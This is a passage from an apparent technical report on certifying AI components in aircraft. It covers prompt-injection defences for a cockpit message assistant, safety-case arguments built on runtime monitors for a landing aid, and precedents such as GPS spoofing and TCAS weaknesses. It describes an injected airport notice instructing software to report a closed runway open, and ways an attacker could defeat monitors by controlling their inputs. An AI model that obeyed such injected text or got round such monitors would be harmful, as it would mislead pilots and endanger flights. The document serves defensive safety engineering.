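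With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under those policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1, because it hid untrusted data in variables and the policies therefore still allowed it to act.

Few researchers have tested these designs against attackers who adapt to them, although such attackers defeated most earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against least-privilege rules. They used a small open model and repeated the study three times. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time, though they caution that this attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced task completion from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

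There are few public accounts of such designs in commercial use. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes extending the two-model design to several agents with different clearance levels in a product that approves and denies requests for access to company systems.

### The cockpit assistant

The message assistant has only a few functions, so its manufacturer could write a fixed plan for each instead of letting a model write programs in flight. The pilot would choose a function from a menu, and the only language model on board would be the quarantined one.

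Fixed plans are also easier to certify. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues translates a plan into a finite set of states and has a *model checker*, a program that examines every possible path, look for violations before anything runs. One rule for the assistant might be

AG(draft_reply ⇒ clearance_authenticated)

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule forbids drafting a reply to any clearance whose sender the system has not verified. Because the method treats loops conservatively, it may reject a safe plan. That would be a nuisance in flight but matters little during design, when engineers can rewrite the plan.

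The labels might look like this:

| Data | Label | What the data may affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pilot's menu choices | Trusted | Which plan runs |
| Standard fields of a clearance from a verified sender | Trusted | Altitudes, headings and frequencies in a draft |
| Free text in clearances and airline messages | Untrusted | Summaries |
| Weather reports and airport notices | Untrusted | Summaries |
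| Anything the language model writes | Untrusted | Summaries |

The assistant could display summaries and drafts but would have no tool for sending a message, activating a flight plan or silencing an alert. The pilot would do those things through the normal controls. Verifying who sent a message would require better authentication than many cockpit text applications have today.

Suppose an attacker inserts instructions into a notice about a closed runway, directing any software that reads it to report the runway open and draft an acceptance of a descent to 3,000 feet. When the pilot asks for a summary of the notices, the plan fetches them, sends each to a separate model call and displays the results. The plan has no step that creates a draft, so none appears, whatever the notice says. If the pilot later asks for a reply to a real clearance, ordinary code copies the altitude from the clearance,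 so the notice cannot affect the altitude in the reply. These guarantees hold as long as the attacker cannot alter the plans, the labels or the code that enforces them.

The attacker's other instruction may still work, and the summary may report the runway open.

### False statements that a pilot believes

A permission rule checks where a statement came from and what it may be used for, but not whether it is true. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, which is reasonable for an office assistant whose harmful acts go through tools. In a cockpit, the reply is the dangerous output, because a pilot who believes a false summary may act on it, and the attacker then doesn't need the assistant's permissions. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can apply policies to replies as well, but a policy that let only trusted text reach the pilot would block every summary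 of an airport notice. Narisetty and colleagues list misleading summaries among the harms these designs don't defend against, and Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation.

Restricting the form of a model's answer gives only limited protection, because the answer can still be wrong. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes or a no, which leaves no room for a hidden instruction, and a policy may then accept the answer as safe to act on. But if the question is whether a runway is open, a wrong answer can still cause an accident.

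An ordinary program can check part of the content. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) explains that each notice carries a five-letter code for its subject and condition. QMRLC means a closed runway, QMXLC a closed taxiway and QICAS an instrument landing system out of service. A program could display the code's meaning beside each summary and flag any contradiction. This would catch the false report of an open runway but not a summary that named the wrong taxiway, because the code gives only the subject and condition. The offices that issue notices verify the sender and the format, so a false notice from a genuine source could also carry a false code.

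It also helps if the display lets the assistant highlight and reorder messages but never hide one. A pilot can then always find the original, although an attacker might still push an important notice to the bottom of a long list. Asking pilots to compare every summary with its original may protect less in practice than in theory, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A pilot who reads every original also gains little from the summaries.

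### Whether a restricted model is still worth having

One could object that these restrictions remove the reason for installing a language model. In the design above, a menu replaces free requests and ordinary code fills in the drafts. A conventional program could sort the notices by code. The language model is left with summarising free text, which is also the source of the remaining harm.

When Peters-Gill and colleagues separated instructions from data, the two strongest models' task completion fell by 7 to 21 percentage points across two benchmarks, but they still completed about two-thirds of the tasks or more. Weaker models lost far more on the adapted AgentDojo, so the loss will probably shrink as models improve. The heavier losses under strict policies come largely from tasks in which untrusted text has to decide an action, such as paying a bill described in a file, and an aircraft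 manufacturer should want a component that can't do those tasks.

Reading tasks can suffer too, though. In the general office part of AgentDojo, Progent halved the number of tasks completed, although none of the attacks on the small model had worked even without protection. A language model wrote Progent's rules for each task, and a manufacturer that writes and tests rules for a handful of functions should do better. None of these benchmarks measures cockpit work. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* cites a 2026 benchmark on which current models fall well short of experts on aviation questions even without an attacker.

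An applicant would therefore need to have pilots try both the restricted assistant and a plain display that sorts notices by code, using real messages, and compare how many important notices they miss. If pilots miss fewer with the assistant, the language model is still useful despite the restrictions. If they do no better, the plain display is the safer choice, because an attacker cannot manipulate it through the wording of a message.

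## The safety argument, premise by premise

A manufacturer that has contained a component still has to convince the authority that the containment works. Authorities have not settled how much evidence is enough when both sides know that an attacker can fool the component, so the manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is sufficient. It usually does this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are already required in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control, according to Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

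A safety case for the landing aid can succeed without any claim that its neural network resists attack, but only if the aircraft has another trustworthy way to determine its position.

### Claims, strategies and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, which many industries use, the top of the tree is a claim about the system. A strategy explains how to split that claim into smaller ones, and the splitting continues until a test result, a proof or some other evidence can support each claim directly. Part of the tree for a landing aid that guides the aircraft down to 60 m might contain these elements:

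| Element | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The aircraft never goes below 60 m while the landing aid is guiding it |
| Strategy | Consider each route by which the aid's output can affect the flight path |
| Smaller claim | The monitor hands over early enough at the steepest permitted descent |
| Evidence | Flight tests of that handover |
| Assumption | The altimeter never reads more than 1 m too high |
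| Context | Approaches to runways in the aircraft's terrain database |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related notation called *claims, arguments, evidence*, in which "argument" means only the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Writing this rule down is useful because it can be wrong even when the evidence is sound. For example, a flight test at one airport is good evidence about that airport, but somebody has to explain why the result holds at the others.

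Many systems need similar arguments, so engineers publish *patterns*, which are pieces of argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Reusing an argument saves work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous if the argument does not suit the new system. They say patterns can reduce that danger because they keep the essence of the argument and leave out the details of the original system.

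### Where the standard machine-learning pattern breaks

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides a full set of patterns for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
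2. Turn them into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the choices made.
5. Verify it on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the system and test it there.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg and colleagues (2022) apply the process to a car's pedestrian emergency braking and report that it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

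Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for stop signs. Within 80 m of a sign, the detector must find it correctly in 95% of camera frames. Stage 2 turns this and two related requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure. The detector must keep that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

That last condition is the difficult one for the landing aid. Under the 2021 guidance, the requirements "shall always include requirements for performance and robustness", and the 2025 version still treats both as a minimum. Each requirement needs evidence from testing, formal proof or both. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but are similar to it, and their examples are flooded roads and failed sensors. A developer can test for those,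 but a detector that passes every test for rain and fog could still be fooled by stickers like the ones Eykholt and colleagues put on a real stop sign.

Formal proof doesn't fill the gap. Paterson and colleagues report that proofs of robustness to small input changes do not yet scale to many industrial networks. Hawkins and colleagues point out that even where they do, a proof that one image is safe from pixel changes below 0.06 is of little use for predicting how the network will handle rain. It is even less useful for predicting how the network will handle a printed sheet on the grass.

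An applicant can therefore complete the pattern by limiting robustness to weather and wear and leaving attackers out of the case. If the applicant includes attackers, one branch of the tree has no adequate evidence. Leaving them out is hard to justify under the guidance, because security requirements count as safety requirements if they affect how dangerous the model's output is, and they plainly do for the landing aid.

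The 2021 guidance also offers a partial solution. Redundancy from parts that do not use machine learning may reduce what the component has to achieve. Developers must record erroneous inputs, including those from "adversarial behaviours", and the system must remain acceptably safe despite the erroneous outputs they predict. For a component with an irreducible weakness, developers can predict that any output is possible. The 2025 version replaces this record with a log of deployment assumptions and refers readers to system-level guidance for redundancy and recovery. Since AMLAS covers only the component, an applicant would do best to use it for ordinary errors and deal with attacks in the safety case for the whole system.

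### Attackers and defeaters

A *security-informed safety case* treats deliberate interference as something that could make a safety claim false. Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud argued in 2013 that a system that is not secure cannot be called safe, and that accounting for security changes much of an existing safety case. For example, an attacker may tamper with parts before delivery. Protections also weaken as attackers improve, so a claim that was true at approval may become false.

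Engineers call a stated reason why a claim might be false a *defeater*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim, such as "the aid reported the wrong runway position when we put a sheet on the grass". An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason why the evidence, even if true, may not support the claim. If the evidence is an error rate of one in 10,000 on random images, an undercutting defeater is "unless somebody chooses the image".

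Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) collected defeaters from real safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched 20 years of literature but found only six usable arguments in ten papers, because few companies publish their safety cases and many published ones mention no defeaters. The defeaters fell into seven groups: logical fallacies, changes in operating conditions, weak evidence, faulty requirements, structural flaws, adversarial action and uncertainty. Logical fallacies have 18 subtypes, but adversarial action has one, "malicious intent", illustrated by somebody jamming a drone's radio link. The paper leaves the detail to existing classifications of attacks. The imbalance may not be typical, given the small sample, but an applicant who used the list as a checklist would get little help with attackers.

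*Arguing from ignorance*, one of the listed fallacies, means treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. "Our testers could not fool the network, so it is robust" is an example, and most of the broken defences against prompt injection relied on similar reasoning.

### An argument that gives the attacker every output

The alternative is to assume from the start that the attacker chooses everything the landing aid outputs. The case then rests on six premises:

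1. Every effect of the component passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor and fallback keep the aircraft safe whatever the component outputs.
3. An attacker who controls the component cannot also control the monitor's inputs.
4. The manufacturer has developed the monitor and fallback to the level that severity demands.
5. The aircraft can safely do without the component, even if an attacker often forces it to.
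6. The manufacturer and the airlines check these assumptions in service.

If all six hold, the system is acceptably safe without any claim that the component resists attack. During an attack, the chance that the component causes an accident on a given approach is at most

Pr(monitor fails) + Pr(fallback fails) + Pr(monitor's measurements are wrong)

These are ordinary failure rates of conventional equipment, and none of them depends on the network. Multiplying their sum by a factor for the network's own resistance to attack could understate the risk. An applicant that claimed the network stops 99% of attacks could justify protective equipment that fails 100 times as often. An attacker who found a pattern that always works would then make accidents 100 times as likely as the authority had accepted.

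The closest published pattern is the monitor template that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the safety consultancy Adelard in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. It has separate claims for the learned sensor, the *guards* that detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region, and the recovery action. A further claim covers why the three together make the system safe. The template includes a case for the sensor, whereas the six-premise argument relies on the landing aid's accuracy only to show that the aid is useful.

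### Every effect passes through the monitor

The landing aid sends its position to the pilots' displays as well as to the autopilot. If the monitor guarded only the autopilot, a pilot flying by hand could follow a false runway position on the display and fly into the ground. The same switch therefore needs to control both, so that the aid's position disappears from the displays when the monitor hands over.

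To support this premise, the manufacturer can list every connection that leaves the component's computer. It can then replace the network with a test program that sends arbitrary values down each connection as fast as the hardware allows, and confirm that nothing gets past the monitor.

The manufacturer needs a list of connections, which is finite and which an inspector can check against the wiring and the software configuration. This is enough even if nobody can list every effect. A similar objection, that it is impossible to identify all hazardous events, came up in workshops that Bloomfield and colleagues held to find defeaters for their templates. A later modification could still break the premise, for instance if an engineer connected the runway position to an automatic braking function. The case should therefore be reopened whenever anything new uses the aid's output.

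### The aircraft stays safe whatever the output

The evidence for this premise is the proof behind the handover rule, the calculated height margin, measurements of every delay, and flight tests in which a program steers toward the boundary as hard as it can.

Not every monitor can do this job. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, divides monitors into three kinds:

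- *Environment monitors* check that conditions match those the component was designed for. A sheet on the grass in clear weather would pass.
- *Health monitors* look inside the component for signs of uncertainty. They usually belong to the component or depend on its outputs, and an attacked network can be very confident in a wrong answer.
- *Behaviour monitors* keep the outputs or the system within known safe limits.

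Only a behaviour monitor supports a claim that covers every possible output. Research on vision-based landing also uses other checks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) mentions earlier work that tests whether the points a network marks on the runway are geometrically consistent. That should catch many ordinary errors, but an attack that moved the whole runway a few metres sideways might leave its shape intact. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors on runway detection, where an early warning can trigger a protective response. Such warnings are useful, but the safety argument should not depend on them.

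Adelard also raises the most serious doubt about this premise, which is that for a complex task it may be impossible to define a permitted region that is both safe and useful. A narrow region is easy to monitor but gives up much of the benefit of using AI. Adelard adds that a conventional backup is unlikely to exist, because the AI does something that conventional systems cannot, so control will probably pass to a human.

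This doubt has a good answer for a landing aid that stops at 60 m, because the permitted region is defined by height above the terrain and the fallback only has to climb away. The doubt is much harder to answer if the aid guides the aircraft to touchdown, because the permitted region then shrinks to the runway.

### The attacker cannot also control the monitor's inputs

A sceptical authority should question this premise most closely. It is a claim about what attackers can do, which the argument was meant to avoid. Somebody who can lay a sheet beside a runway can perhaps bring a radio transmitter too. In 2019 Harshad Sathaye and colleagues at Northeastern University used commercially available software radios to send false instrument-landing signals, and made a simulated aircraft touch down well to one side of its target.

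One reply is that the weakness has moved to where engineers can address it. No known method makes the network robust, but engineers can compare the radio position with satellite navigation and motion sensors, authenticate some signals, and score the remaining attack paths with the ordinary avionics security method. The other is that the monitor for the 60 m version mainly needs height and a terrain map, and a sheet on the grass cannot change a pressure altimeter's reading.

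The other reply is that an attacker who can falsify these radio signals undetected can already endanger aircraft that carry no AI, because airliners use the signals to land. Adding the landing aid does not make that attack easier if the aircraft still goes around whenever the two positions disagree. This reply holds only if an aircraft with the aid does nothing riskier than one without it. If the airline used the aid to justify landing in worse visibility, the risk from a false radio signal could grow, and the applicant would have to reassess it.

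The evidence should include a joint attack, in which one team of testers gets both the sheet and the transmitter and tries to produce two false positions that agree. Tests of each source alone would miss this, and so would any calculation that treats the two as independent. In an example of such a calculation from Bloomfield and colleagues, five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time give a majority verdict that is right 99.1% of the time. If one attack fools three of the sensors in the same way, the majority is wrong.

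### The monitor and fallback are good enough

Where a failure could have a catastrophic effect, the monitor, switch and fallback need level A. The evidence for that is conventional: traced requirements, reviewed code and tests that cover the code's structure. The parts that stop an attack also need a security assurance level and a refutation campaign.

A suitable monitor can be hard to provide. One that compares positions depends on receivers, a terrain database and the software that combines them, and each of these has to meet the required standard. Some functions may not allow a conventional monitor. Adelard notes that the behaviour of some AI systems may be so complex that only another AI system can monitor it, perhaps a simpler or more explainable one. The applicant would then have to justify a second learned component, which may have the same kind of weakness.

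Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards, because we need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and learned parts might make a guard's behaviour unverifiable. The same rule should apply here. If a function cannot have a conventional monitor, the applicant should narrow the function until a conventional monitor can check it.

High assurance does not make a monitor's limits correct, however. Level A software can enforce the wrong minimum height perfectly, so the flight tests of the margin are still necessary.

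### The aircraft can do without the component

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that triggering a recovery action too readily can undermine confidence in a system and make the learned part less effective. An attacker may be trying to force a handover, so frequent recovery can no longer be treated as a tuning problem. To show that losing the aid is tolerable, the manufacturer can use a simulator to measure how crews cope with sudden handovers, including several in one day, and can calculate the effects on fuel and traffic if every arriving aircraft had to go around one evening.

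The harder problem appears after a few years of service. Crews get less practice at approaches without the aid, airlines begin to schedule flights that depend on it, and an airport may retire its older equipment. Each of these decisions is reasonable alone, but together they make an optional aid essential.

An airline can prevent this by planning every flight as though the aid will fail. The aircraft carries enough fuel to reach an airport where it can land without the aid, and crews regularly fly approaches with the aid switched off. These precautions cost money and remove part of the commercial case for the aid. If the manufacturer's business case depends on airlines skipping them, the premise is false and the authority should refuse certification.

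Some functions meet this condition easily, such as Pai's warning system for "No Entry" signs. Pilots already look out for the signs and the system only adds a warning, so the safety assessment classifies loss of the system as minor.

### Checks in service

An applicant can give each assumption an owner, a measurement and a limit. If the height margin assumes a handover within half a second, for example, the aircraft can record how long each handover takes, and any that takes longer triggers a review. Paterson and colleagues include checks like these in the deployment argument. They describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify the cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified before the system was used in practice.

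Attacks may be so rare that years of service include none, in which case the record would be no evidence that the protections work. The checks should therefore focus on what ordinary flights reveal, such as delays, altimeter errors, disagreements between the camera and the radio, and the number of forced handovers. Checking the premise about monitor inputs takes more than flight data, because new radio equipment on the market can weaken that premise without showing up in any aircraft's records.

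Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI system often cannot freeze it, because another company may update the underlying model without notice. Such an update undermines a safety case that relies on the model's own behaviour. If the case already allows for any output, most of it still holds after the network is retrained, provided that the network's connections and computing load stay the same. The manufacturer would mainly have to recheck how often the new network triggers a handover.

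### When the component is the only source of truth

The premise that the attacker cannot control the monitor's inputs can fail when the landing aid guides an aircraft to touchdown at a remote airstrip without a radio landing system. If nothing else on board can locate the runway accurately enough, the monitor has to use the camera too, and whoever controls the scene controls the inputs to both. Better monitor software would not help, because the monitor has no other sufficiently accurate information about the runway's position.

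The message assistant has the same problem when it summarises an airport notice, because a monitor could check the summary only against the notice. A second language model acting as the monitor would read the same words and could be misled by them too. Ordinary code can control the assistant's tools without understanding free text, so the assistant can have a sound safety case for its actions but none for its summaries.

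Some outputs can be checked without an independent source of the right answer. Adelard's examples are modelling an AI-produced design and trying out a planned sequence of actions on a digital copy of the plant. A conventional program can also test a proposed route against terrain and fuel without knowing how the AI found it. These checks work if something trustworthy can recognise a harmful output, even if it could not have produced a good one.

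If engineers can find no practicable control, the applicant may still reduce the component to an extra warning, as in Pai's example. Otherwise, one response that Bloomfield and colleagues list is not deploying the system.

### Published cases from 2025 and 2026

In most recent published work, the safety argument still depends on the component behaving correctly. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign case depends on the detector's accuracy across a range of conditions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* adds evidence about what happens inside the network, on the view that tests on unseen data cannot be enough for an assurance case. This work can strengthen an argument about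 ordinary errors, but a successful attack would still make the central claim false.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) considers more of the system. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving. As it drives, the car computes a confidence score from data quality, model robustness, test adequacy, and current conditions such as light, rain and fog. An attacker's printed pattern would not change any of the measured conditions, so on a bright, dry day the score could stay high during an attack.

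The car's design also shows that a protective function can depend on the component whose failures it should guard against. The emergency brake acts only when the object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the detector, the car continues on its planned path and the brake does nothing. In terms of the six premises, the attacker controls the protective function's input. A simple distance sensor connected directly to the brake would fix this.

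Lee and colleagues apply their patterns to a system that evaluates government tenders. Where a task has no agreed right answer, they argue about *marginal risk*, meaning whether the AI adds risk compared with the existing process. The reply about false radio signals has the same form. It is stronger for aircraft than for tenders because regulators have already certified the conventional landing equipment, whereas Lee and colleagues note that the baseline for many AI systems was never formally certified.

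### The charge of confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and left many hazards open.

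Nancy Leveson generalized this criticism in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis, and noted that little research had tested whether safety cases work.

Supporters have mostly answered by making the search for flaws in the argument part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts that confirmation bias is a natural concern and notes that outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive late and only occasionally. It therefore makes the search for defeaters a documented part of the case, much like a hazard log, and adds the *countercase*, a full argument that the top claim is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team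 has refuted each defeater, changed the system or the argument to overcome it, or recorded it as a remaining doubt.

*Assurance 2.0* also recommends measuring how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One such measure, associated with the statistician I. J. Good, is

log₁₀( Pr(E | C) / Pr(E | not C) )

where E is the evidence and C the claim. Let C be "the network resists attack" and E "it passed a fixed list of attacks". If a robust network would certainly pass and a weak one would pass nine times in ten, the measure is about 0.05, so the test is almost worthless. Now let C be "the monitor hands over in time" and E "it did so in every test across its full range". If a faulty monitor would pass only once in 100 such campaigns, the measure is 2. The probabilities are illustrative, but having to estimate the one for "not C" makes engineers ask what they would have seen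 if they were wrong.

These replies are sensible, but there is little proof that they work. Gohar and colleagues warn that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. They also warn that a fixed list of categories may discourage people from thinking of new ones, and they leave user studies of their own list to future work. Language models can suggest defeaters, but they tend to fabricate some.

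The six-premise argument is vulnerable to the same bias, particularly where it assumes that an attacker cannot reach the monitor's inputs. Everyone on the project will want that to be true, because the safety case fails without it. A countercase is probably the best protection. The manufacturer could pay a separate team to argue that somebody can bring the aircraft down through the landing aid, and give the team enough money for radios, printed sheets and simulator time. The team would need more than nominal independence, since the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose work Haddon-Cave also criticised. It should report directly to the authority, and its objections should stay in the safety case even where the manufacturer believes it has answered them.

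## Tolerated risk and approval in service

Even a safety case that survives a determined countercase leaves some risk. The landing aid's monitor may fail during an attack, or an attacker may falsify its measurements too. An authority has to accept or refuse that risk, then review its decision as attackers improve. Aviation has some experience of this, because airliners already carry certified equipment that acts on radio signals whose sender it cannot verify.

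### Tolerated, ignored and unknown risk

A risk is *tolerated* if somebody with the power to refuse it has examined it and accepted it, for stated reasons and under stated conditions. It is *ignored* if people know about it, or could easily have found it, but nobody has decided whether to accept it. It is *unknown* if nobody has identified it. All three can be equally dangerous on a particular flight, but only a tolerated risk has somebody responsible for noticing when the conditions no longer hold.

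A printed sheet placed beside a runway to fool an AI component is now a known risk. If a manufacturer leaves attackers out of its safety case and the authority doesn't object, both are ignoring that risk.

ICAO's *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025), from the UN's civil aviation agency, describes how organisations can make such decisions. They should set their acceptance criteria before the assessment, and executives should decide if aviation and cybersecurity specialists disagree. The residual risk is

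likelihood × impact × vulnerability

where the first two run from 1 to 5. Vulnerability runs from 0.2, for effective and widely used protection, to 1, where no realistic effective measure exists.

This formula can underrate an irreducible weakness that nobody has attacked yet. Suppose an unprotected landing aid has an impact of 5, a vulnerability of 1 and, because there have been no attacks, a likelihood of 2. The score is 10 out of 25, on the border between medium-low and medium. After the first real attack, the likelihood rises to 5 and the score to 25, although the aircraft has not changed. ICAO suggests that users first check whether authorities already recognise another method, as they do for aircraft certification. Anyone who uses the formula for a weakness like this should set the likelihood to 5 from the start.

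### Three tests for accepting a risk

British safety law requires many risks to be *as low as reasonably practicable*. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an owner may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In symbols, the owner may leave it out if

C > k · n · L

where C is the cost of the measure, n the expected number of accidents it would prevent, L the loss from one accident, and k a factor above 1 that favours safety.

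Nobody can estimate n for an attacker, but the formula still gives a break-even value. Suppose a radio cross-check costs €5 million over the life of a fleet, an accident costs €500 million, and k is 3. Break-even n is then 5 ÷ (3 × 500), or one accident prevented per 300 fleet lifetimes. To justify leaving out the cross-check, the manufacturer would have to argue that it would prevent fewer accidents than that, which would be hard when the attack needs only a printer.

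This test works well for a weakness that can't be removed, because it can require measures that don't cure the weakness. Narrowing the component's function also counts as a measure. If a plain display that sorts notices by code serves pilots as well as the message assistant, the assistant's extra risk is not as low as reasonably practicable. The test does not by itself set a maximum risk, so a very dangerous component could pass if every improvement were expensive. In aviation, the severity targets have to set that maximum.

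A second test is whether the new system is *no worse than the present one*. French railways use a version of this test, requiring a new system to be "overall at least as good" as a comparable existing one. The word "overall" is a problem because a landing aid could prevent several ordinary accidents a decade and still give attackers a new way to cause one. An authority should therefore make the comparison twice, once without an attacker and once with an attacker who can fool the component whenever they like. A landing aid that stops at 60 m and has an independent monitor might pass both comparisons. The message assistant passes the second only if a pilot misled by its summary is no worse off than a pilot who had only the original notices, which is hard to show.

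The third test is *net benefit*, which medical regulators use and aircraft certifiers mostly cannot. It also suits ordinary faults better than attacks, because a benefit estimate is an average over many flights, while one adversarial pattern can cause errors in every copy of a network in the same week. Net benefit can help an authority choose between two designs that are both safe enough, or decide whether an extra warning is worth its false alarms. It should not be used to justify approving a component whose manipulation could crash an aircraft.

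### False satellite positions

The nearest precedent is satellite navigation. *Jamming* drowns out the satellites' weak signals, and *spoofing* replaces them with false ones that make the receiver calculate a wrong position or time. Spoofing is more like the printed sheet, since both mislead a sensor that is working normally.

Interference with satellite navigation has grown quickly. Reports of jamming rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, and reports of spoofing rose 193%, according to *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), an Aviación al Día article on the airline association's yearly review. Rediff's *GPS Interference* gives IATA's estimate of 59 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025. Other counts are hard to compare with these. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents worldwide in 2024. India recorded 1,951 cases in the two years after it made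 reporting compulsory, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. EASA (2026) listed 43 regions of airspace affected by interference in the week to 25 November 2026, six of which showed signs of spoofing.

Few of these events can have ended in an accident. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents of all kinds in 38.7 million flights in 2025. If the rate of 59 per 1,000 held for all those flights, there were about 2.3 million signal losses. Even if interference had caused all 51 accidents, that would be one accident in about 45,000 losses. This figure is reassuring about current interference. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from an attacker who wants to crash an airliner, because much of the spoofing near war zones is aimed at drones and missiles, and airliners happen to be in range.

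Authorities have responded mainly with warnings and procedures. In July 2026, EASA issued the fourth revision of its safety bulletin on the subject. EASA asks national authorities to publish notices about affected areas, and airlines to train crews, check positions by other means and prepare procedures that do not need satellites. It also asks air traffic services to keep their ground-based radio aids working. Careen, IATA's head of operations, also wants ground aids kept until robust alternatives exist, and says in the presentation *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that there is "no single technical fix".

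Redesign has been slower. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase strategy. Boeing uses an event monitor to log the symptoms of interference and each aircraft's location at the time. Those symptoms can extend well beyond the navigation display. EASA lists shifted clocks, false terrain warnings and errors in positions calculated from both satellite data and the aircraft's motion sensors. It now asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative effects on their products. Designers had connected the satellite receiver to one system after another, each for a good reason, so a false position could spread through all of them. The manufacturer of a landing aid can avoid this by controlling every connection from the start.

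GAO found in September 2026 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had identified the threat of spoofing and jamming but had not completed its risk and mitigation assessments, which puts the risk somewhere between tolerated and ignored. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) adds that the FAA has no continuous monitoring, which officials attributed to the budget, so it can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. Interference around Dallas in 2022, which GAO attributes to spoofing, delayed more than 230 departures.

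### False traffic

TCAS II, the collision avoidance equipment on today's airliners, queries nearby aircraft by radio for their altitude and measures their distance. If one comes too close, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots must follow within seconds. The United States has required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats since 1993.

On 21 January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published an advisory about it. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* describes two weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated in a laboratory:

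| Weakness | What an attacker could do | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2024-9310 | Make false aircraft appear and possibly trigger instructions to climb or descend | None available |
| CVE-2024-11166 | Imitate a ground station and switch off those instructions | Upgrade to ACAS X or to a newer type of transponder |

CISA considered both vulnerabilities unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory, because an attack needs very specific conditions, and it knew of no public exploitation. Its judgement about difficulty is less firm than it sounds, since the advisory calls both attacks highly complex but uses a low complexity rating for the second in its severity score.

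TCAS stayed in service. CISA told organisations to report suspicious activity and named an upgrade for the weakness that upgrading can address. Nobody proposed removing collision warnings from airliners, which would have deprived every flight of a proven protection to prevent an attack nobody had seen.

### False landing guidance

An instrument landing system guides an aircraft with two radio beams, one for direction and one for the descent path, or *glide path*. The receiver compares the strength of two tones in each beam and cannot check who transmitted them. In 2019 experiments, Sathaye and colleagues showed that an attacker can shift the reading either by overpowering the real transmitter or by sending a weaker signal with only one of the tones. Their false signals moved simulated touchdowns by distances ranging from 18 m to more than 50 m.

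A false glide path is hard to notice because it can have the normal slope. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, calculate that on a standard 3° approach, moving the aiming point 1 km along the runway changes the aircraft's height by only

1,000 m × tan 3° ≈ 52 m.

Other users are kept off nearby frequencies to protect landing signals from interference, but this does not stop an attacker. Ground equipment also monitors the accuracy of the real beam. EASA's bulletin on satellite interference recommends the instrument landing system as a backup because it keeps working when satellite navigation does not. Neither signal is authenticated, but the backup is still sensible because falsifying both consistently is much harder than falsifying one.

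### What the precedent supports

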